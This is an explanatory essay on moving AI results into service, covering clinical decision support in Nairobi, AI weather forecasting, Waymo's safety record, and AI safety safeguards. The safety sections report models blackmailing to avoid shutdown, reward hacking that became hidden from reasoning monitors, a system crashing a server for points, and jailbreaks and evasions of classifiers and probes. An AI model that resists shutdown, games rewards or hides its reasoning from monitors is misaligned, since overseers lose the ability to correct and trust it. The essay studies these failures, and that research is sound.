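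### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Language models already beat physicians on many written medical tests, and Penda wanted one to check its clinicians' work.

Penda's first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Penda reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool, and the new version uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge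 it before continuing, but still makes the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much of the work went into timing. Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. The engineers made the check run whenever the clinician left a field of the record instead. Dismissing a red alert also counted as leaving a field, so it could set off another alert, a loop they found and fixed in testing. They also added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting for warnings that never came.

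Testing also missed a fault that Penda's staff saw when they watched clinicians at work in every clinic. Advice was arriving too late to use because the system slowed down as more people used it at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda had also considered speed when choosing the model, judging that a slower one with better reasoning would have less effect if clinicians had moved on before it answered.

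From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. The tool also ran during the second group's visits, but it recorded its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

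### What changed when Penda coached its clinicians

In the first month Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to persuade them. About 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, much the same as in the group that could not see the warnings. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

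The reductions in errors, compared with clinicians who did not have the tool, mostly grew as well:

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. In the main period, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits.

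Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of the improvement. But Penda also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the alerts during the first month, and clinicians had time to get used to the tool, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool, but did not fall among the others.

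In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had flagged the danger in shadow mode, which logged alerts without showing them to clinicians. The alerts might not have saved either patient, but they could only help if clinicians saw them.

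OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and chose the physicians who rated the visits. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They worked from written records, and the tool led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

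### The trial that measured patients

A registered trial began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days and had experts decide whose treatment had failed.

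Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. However, patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but less than 9% of the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range included no effect, running from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

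The decisions on paper improved again, and the odds that experts would judge a treatment plan appropriate were about 70% higher with the tool. Experts also considered 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' responses were not justified.

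Despite those figures, the clinicians may not be to blame for the missing benefit. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it did not test the tool together with the kind of persuasion that Korom and colleagues had found important. Some clinicians in the group without the tool may also have learned from it during the earlier study. Even better compliance might not have produced a visible difference, because about 98% of patients had no treatment failure with or without the tool, which left little to improve. An estimate made after the trial found that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes, such as hospital admission and death, would require more than 100,000 patients.

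Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with catching a child's illness that she would have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A tool could catch several such cases a year and still show no measurable effect in a trial of this size.

### Weather forecasts

Weather offices traditionally forecast by solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups showed that a trained model could forecast as well or better. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, lists FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast among the early successes. Such a model learns to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. It forecasts further ahead by using each prediction as the next starting point.

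The early AI weather models produced maps that were too smooth and lacked the small features of real weather. Average squared error, a common way to score forecasts, can reward this smoothness. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances, and the other will stay dry. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 mm in both, for an average squared error of 200. Predicting 10 mm in each town is never right, but its average squared error is only 100. Even so, a forecast that kept the 20 mm would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a town might flood.

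The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves the national weather services of its member states, built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS ran four times a day in a test phase from October 2023, with public forecasts. It entered regular service on 25 February 2025, after producing about 2,000 sets of forecasts that users could compare with the actual weather.

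Operational service required timely forecasts and user support as well as forecast skill. A weather service has to deliver its forecast on time, whereas a researcher can rerun a failed experiment the next day. According to a director at ECMWF, an operational system has to be open to everyone, with staff ready to help users day and night. The centre's user guide directs users to a support portal, a user forum and a way to report bugs. *What you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models* (Plumridge and Haiden, 2025), a webinar for working forecasters, included a session on the models' known issues. ECMWF (2026) also publishes a schedule of coming changes so that users can prepare.

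Sixteen months of public testing did not remove every fault from ECMWF's AI weather model. ECMWF released a new version in August 2025 to correct a problem with precipitation. Part of the testing had covered an earlier model, which the version that entered service in February replaced.

ECMWF (2025) reported that its AI model outperformed leading physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used roughly a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. These are the centre's own figures, but outsiders can check its accuracy claims against the weather. The AI model runs alongside the physics-based one, so forecasters have another forecast to consult if one looks wrong. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan explain in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that most machine-learning forecasts depend on ECMWF's physics-based work. They train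 on its reconstruction of past weather and start from its estimate of the atmosphere's current state. AI forecasts are therefore cheap partly because their cost doesn't include the supercomputing behind that work.

### From a desert race to a taxi service

In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile course through the Mojave Desert, in a race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The year before, no vehicle had covered even eight miles. The course was closed, however, and had no pedestrians, cyclists or ordinary traffic.

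In 2009, Google started a self-driving car project that later became the company Waymo. Its driverless taxi service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 15 years after the race, and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver.

Waymo's cars kept encountering rare situations after the service opened. In February 2024 the company recalled its software because two of its cars, minutes apart, had hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Later recalls in 2024 and 2025 followed a collision with a telephone pole, collisions with gates and chains, and cars that drove past stopped school buses. These recalls are usually software updates, so the company can repair its whole fleet without bringing each car to a garage. The drawback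 of identical software is that every car can make the same mistake, as the two that hit the pickup did, whereas two human drivers might have reacted differently.

### The crash record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

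| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 271 million miles are close to the 275 million death-free miles in RAND's calculation, but Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

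The result has also held up as the service has grown. An earlier Waymo paper found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles, and the figure at 271.3 million miles was 93%. If the early advantage had come from a few easy streets, it would probably have shrunk as the mileage grew almost fivefold.

### What the crash figures can prove

Waymo has an interest in the result when it calculates its own safety record, and several of the choices behind the human figures could favour the company. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. This adjustment makes little difference to the comparison. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about three-quarters lower.

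Location matters more. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts each city's rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. A mistake in that adjustment could change the result noticeably. The estimate excludes motorways.

The best outside check on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human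 drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The two analyses use different methods but agree closely on injuries. The overall IIHS result varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the national reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

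Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, object more generally that regulators collect crash reports to spot defects, but people then use them to compare safety. That comparison also requires knowing how far each fleet drove, on which roads, and whether each company recorded the same kinds of event. Lin and colleagues apply the same criticism to California's records of test drivers taking over from self-driving cars, which the state's motor vehicle department presents as an account of each company's testing, not as a ranking. Waymo's much lower takeover rate than Zoox's between 2017 and 2019 may therefore partly reflect where and how the two companies tested.

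Lin and colleagues accept that studies that account for miles driven and compare similar roads are stronger evidence. But they point out that the company with the best data is also the one being evaluated, a problem that better statistics cannot remove. Independent researchers could check Waymo only because it chose to publish its mileage.

Even a perfect comparison would apply only to the conditions in which the data were collected. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it does not show that a self-driving car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The miles were also driven over several years as the software changed, and a future update could be less safe than the average of earlier versions. For someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi in Phoenix today, the evidence still strongly favors the Waymo.

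### Why some results reached service sooner

| | Thai eye screening | Penda's AI Consult | AIFS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | Over 90% accuracy on eye scans | Language models beat physicians on written tests | Trained models match physics-based forecasts | Vehicles finish a desert course |
| Time to service | About 7 years from the first Thai partnership to a national licence | 11 months from the first version to the redesigned one | 2–3 years from the first research models | 15 years from the race to a public service |
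| What broke or was missing | Poor photographs, slow internet | Badly timed alerts, slow replies, ignored advice | Small-scale detail, support for users | Experience of traffic and rare situations |
| What people changed | Began redesigning clinic routines | Timing, speed, coaching | Round-the-clock support, training, updates | Software, one city at a time |
| Measured outcome | Caught more serious cases than specialists | Fewer errors, no proven gain in health | Up to 20% better on some measures | About 80% fewer injury crashes |

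The times are only roughly comparable, because a desert race was much further from a taxi service than GraphCast was from a weather forecast.

ECMWF produces the data that AIFS starts from, so the model received much the same kind of input in service as in training. Google, by contrast, could not control the lighting in Thai clinics, and its model faced a distribution shift when nurses took pictures under ceiling lights. Waymo is in between, since it chooses its cities but not the other drivers in them. How much conditions in use differ from those in the laboratory therefore depends partly on who supplies the inputs, and premise 2 of the hardening argument is weaker where the operator supplies them.

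The fields also differ in how quickly mistakes show up. A forecaster knows within days whether it rained. At Penda, nearly all patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even thousands of visits may not reveal whether the advice helped. Serious car crashes are easy to recognise but so rare that Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to record a few.

Three of the four projects kept existing staff or models in place. Specialists checked every image in the Thai study, Penda's clinicians kept the final decision, and ECMWF still runs its physics-based model. Waymo removed the human driver and took the longest to enter service. Four cases are too few to show that removing the driver was the reason, but engineers can release a system earlier if someone else can catch its mistakes.

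### The projects that never reached service

The four systems are a biased sample because all of them reached service or came close. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, accounted for 50 of the crashes that IIHS considered serious enough to report to the police. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its taxi service in December 2024. IIHS had mileage figures only for Waymo, so it could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

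The projects that lasted had other unusual advantages. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had already tried a simpler system of automatic reminders. ECMWF had decades of experience checking forecasts, and Google could afford to fund a car project for more than ten years without a public service. A clinic or company without those advantages might do the same engineering work and still fail.

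This bias makes it hard to tell from success stories whether engineering caused the success. Suppose 160 of 200 projects do extensive engineering and 40 do little, and a tenth of each group goes into use. Sixteen of the 20 successful projects will have done extensive engineering, even though it made no difference to their chances. A historian who studied only those 20 could easily conclude that extensive engineering was essential.

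Comparisons within a single project avoid some of this problem. The clinicians at Penda worked for the same organisation, with the same patients and the same model. After engineers fixed the delays and colleagues began coaching, unresolved warnings fell by about half among the clinicians who could see them. This is better evidence for the value of such work than many examples of products that succeeded after similar work.

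The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because people seldom write about transfers that went smoothly. To get a fairer sample, one could start with the research, such as every eye disease classifier published in 2016, and follow each one whether or not it was ever used on patients.

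## How have AI safety research results become working safeguards?

The AI systems in clinics and cars had to work in dim rooms, on slow networks and in unusual traffic. A safeguard on a language model must also withstand people who are trying to defeat it, without hindering the far larger number of users who mean no harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have each described taking such a safeguard from research towards a product, though each company evaluated its own work.

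### The classifier that refused 44% of requests

A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets around a model's safety training. A *universal* jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic worried most about these, because an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon would need many correct answers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers to guard a language model. One screens the user's prompt, and the other checks the response as the model generates it and can stop it partway. The team wrote a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They could cover a new danger by changing the rules and retraining the classifiers.

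Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. No submission got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. This was a strong research result, but the prototype was not commercially usable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

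One attacker seemed to have succeeded. The fault was in the code around the classifier. After the classifier flagged an answer, that code let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words), and it would have done so even if the classifier had been perfect.

To make a usable version, the team built the classifiers from a smaller model, greatly extended the rules on harmless content and reset the thresholds for blocking. Running the model with the new classifiers cost 23.7% more than running it without them. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

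The fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38 points exaggerates the improvement, because the rules also changed. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the later classifiers covered only chemical weapons. Under the original rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The human attackers had tested only the prototype. The improved version faced automated attacks instead and blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. In January 2025, no single version had both a low refusal rate and thousands of hours of testing by human attackers.

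Small refusal rates matter because dangerous requests are so rare that most alarms are false, as with the detector of diseased plants. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a classifier refuses one in 2,000, at least 98% of its refusals are mistakes.

### A cheaper version, a year later

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the separate question and answer screens with one classifier that checks the answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless on their own. The new classifier was harder to evade but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

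Two classifiers split the work. The first uses little compute and checks everything, passing anything suspicious to a better classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the first classifier can be made more sensitive.

The last step was to replace the first classifier with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal states. These are the numbers the model computes to produce its next word. A linear probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000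 times as many.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The classifier scores those exchanges too, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so combining them provides better redundancy than combining two nearly identical models.

Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of requests.

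| System | Cost (old pair = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The cost figures have different baselines. The 23.7% from January 2025 is a percentage of the cost of running the model, while the 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the cost of the old classifiers. The 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report in their abstract is relative to the second row, the most expensive of the four systems. If the old classifiers in this table also added 23.7% to the cost of the model, the new system would add about 0.8%, but this is a rough guess because the two papers used different models.

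Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but they measured the old pair of classifiers at 0.073% themselves, which makes the improvement about a third. The new system also refused more requests than either of the two before it. The refusal rate depends partly on the team's choice of threshold, since raising the threshold for blocking lowers the rate. The new system's main improvement was its lower cost.

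The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the final system is harder to break. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If the new system were as weak as the old one, they would still have found at most one about 12% of the time. The questions and bounties had also changed. Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system in the third row, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The month of shadow deployment could not show whether the final system was harder to break, because users never saw the refusals.

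Many of the same people worked on both papers, and they published the cost reduction as research, which doesn't fit easily with the idea in premise 3 that hardening is separate work. But the goal had changed. The first team wanted to know whether classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks at all, while the second had to stop them at a cost that a product could support and without annoying too many customers.

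### A harmful sentence in 900,000 tokens of code

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because a criminal's request can look much like a security engineer's. Probes that did well on short prompts failed on long ones. This distribution shift matters because users can paste whole libraries of code into Gemini.

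The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose it flags any input with an average above zero. Each token of a 20-token harmful request scores +5, and every ordinary token scores −1. Alone, the request averages +5 and the probe flags it. Now put the same request inside harmless code, so that the whole input is 900,000 tokens long, about the length of the long inputs in Google's tests:

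(20 × 5 − 899,980 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.9999

An entirely harmless input would average −1, so the probe can hardly tell them apart.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this, because the highest score is +5 whether the request stands alone or is surrounded by a lot of code. But a single unusually high score can then cause a false alarm, and a longer input has more chances to contain one. If one harmless token in a million scored above zero, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 59% of the time.

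As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest of these averages. If harmful tokens score +5, ordinary ones score −1 and all weights are equal, ten harmful tokens in a row average +5, while a single stray +5 among nine ordinary tokens averages −0.4 and doesn't cause a false alarm. Anthropic's group had smoothed its probe's scores over 16 tokens in training for much the same reason.

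| Method | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first three probes were trained only on short inputs. Training on long ones also works, as the fourth row shows, but it cost 22 times as much because the internal states for long inputs do not fit in the chips' memory. A better way of combining the scores did nearly as well without the extra cost.

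The group also trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data. This helped slightly, as expected from D'Amour's fifty image classifiers. Switching from the simplest design to the best one helped about 13 times as much as picking a seed typically did. Another seed often did much better than the chosen one on the final tests, so the group could not identify the best probe from the validation data.

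### Asking a language model when the probe is unsure

A probe's score also roughly indicates how reliable its classification is. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model to decide. Passing about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their error rate counts a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack because dangerous requests are rare.

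AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best, did part of the design work. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and ended with one about as good as the researchers' own. People still had to build the scoring, which went wrong in surprising ways. In a related search, the system earned points by crashing a server because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success. The researchers then changed the scoring.

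The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of requests that another AI model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their probes also read only what the user writes, not the model's answer.

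The findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini. The seven researchers worked with fifteen people from another Google team to add the probes to the product. The main lesson they could take from the research was that a probe must find a short passage in a very long input, which the usual tests on short prompts had never required.

### Training that fixes only what it resembles

Companies use classifiers and probes as safeguards separate from the model's own behaviour. They also train the model itself to behave well, but good laboratory results from this training have been a poor guide to how the model behaves in other situations.

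In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to its safety training, in which nearly all the examples were chats where the model had no tools. Those examples had been enough for a chatbot, but people were starting to use the model as an agent.

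Kutasov and colleagues tried two fixes on Claude Sonnet 4. The more obvious one was to train the model on dilemmas like those in the test. The other was to train it on examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
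| The same, with the model explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The methods in the last two rows did equally well on the original test, but their results differed on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. In that audit, training on test-like dilemmas brought little benefit, while the model trained to give advice did best. A team that looked only at the original test would have thought both methods had solved the problem. Training on a test also makes it less reliable for detecting other problems.

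Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

Two other methods carried over. The first was to train on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act (not the classifiers' list of rules). This cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though few of the stories resembled the test. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The second method was to add tool descriptions,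 which the model never needed, to ordinary safety exercises.

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5. This research began with a failure in a product, and its results went into later products, like the feedback loops in Kline and Rosenberg's model. Along the way, the training material changed from examples of the right action to explanations of why it is right. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they experimented mostly on smaller models, do not fully know why the methods work, and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

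Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judging that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall impression, with no rate to compare with the table. The two views are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most natural kind of training failed to generalise, and they had to try many datasets to find some that did.

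### A penalty in the wrong place

A company can also know the right precaution and still make a mistake when coding it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for what it writes in this reasoning, the model may keep misbehaving but learn not to mention it. Google therefore avoids penalising written reasoning.

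*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that broke this rule by accident. A penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) was applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

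Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was excluded from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs. The affected run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so it shows how easily an error can defeat the precaution more than it shows damage to a product. The precaution was sound as research, but it failed because the training code applied a penalty to text that should have been excluded. No experiment on the precaution itself would have revealed that error.

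Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful even if nobody makes this mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs, a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning and its ability to control what it writes when it does. Better basic training and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its written reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

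According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey sees this as a reason to improve tools that read a model's internal states directly. Probes are one such tool, and they do not depend on what the model writes. But a probe's weights fit the internal states of one model, so engineers have to train and calibrate a new probe for each replacement model.

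## Who does the engineering work, and how is it valued?

Somebody has to retrain those probes whenever Google replaces a model, and that person may not have helped invent them. A separate team at Google helped the inventors put the probes into Gemini. There are good reasons to divide invention and engineering this way. Haber did not need to learn how to keep a compressor running for six months, and a company that made its best chemists learn this would have left them less time for chemistry.

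The work is also split among more roles than the terms "research" and "engineering" suggest. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* lists data collectors, annotators and developers among the people who supply a model with data, along with database, legal and licensing teams.

Information can get lost at each handover. A paper reports a method and a score, but seldom the settings the researchers tried and dropped, or the habits they no longer notice. In the invented case of the leaf classifier, the photographers knew that every leaf had lain on a grey card, but the ministry knew only that the score was 99%. Doubts get lost in the same way, often before they reach the people who decide whether to use the result.

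### The certainty trough

One might expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to fear it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, called this an oversimplification. He had studied the people who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and he sorted attitudes to a technology by distance from the place where people produce the knowledge about it:

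- The makers know how they got their figures, so they see a good deal of uncertainty.
- Committed users, such as managers and officials whose programme depends on the technology, see the least.
- Outsiders who distrust the institution or back a rival technology see a lot of uncertainty again.

A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore dips in the middle, and the dip is the *certainty trough*.

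The missile case supports the outer end of the curve. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), a commentary on MacKenzie's book *Inventing Accuracy*, quotes examples of people using doubts about missile accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for larger warheads. These doubts served the people who raised them, so an outsider's distrust may reflect an interest in funding a rival program more than any insight into missile guidance.

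The space shuttle gives the clearest numbers on how engineers and managers judged risk. In an appendix to the report on the Challenger accident, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, or about one in 68 flights. Two losses are too few to fix the true rate closely, but they fit the engineers' estimate and rule out the managers'.

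MacKenzie's account is harder to apply to climate models. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them", which is what MacKenzie would predict of a maker. But Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than some users at seeing what was wrong with their own models. She also had trouble telling makers from users, because a climate model is built in several places, and a scientist who makes one part may only use the rest.

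Lahsen's objection applies to machine learning too. People who build a system have access to its weaknesses, but they also have a reason not to look for them. The speech team at Google that was sure its system could not be biased had built that system.

The trough therefore probably holds best for the committed users in the middle. That part matters most for hardening because managers and buyers usually decide when a system has had enough testing.

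### The model work and the data work

People may also neglect a weakness because nobody rewards them for finding it. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as cancer detection, landslide warnings and credit between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The paper's title, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, comes from an interviewee in India who worked in health care.

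The Google researchers were looking for *data cascades*, in which a problem with data causes further problems downstream, often long after anyone could easily fix it. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The researchers traced them to four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A messy physical world | 54.7% | Weather shifted roadside cameras, and a system stopped detecting traffic violations |
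| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Wildlife patrollers disputed a model's poaching forecasts, and most real attacks turned out to be missing from its data |
| Partners with different rewards | 32.1% | Field staff left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor records between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators changed a data format, which cost a medical robotics team four months of data |

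Cascades of the first kind took longest to appear, in some cases two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. For example, teams had trained eye-disease models on clean images, and a few specks of dust in live use made the models fail.

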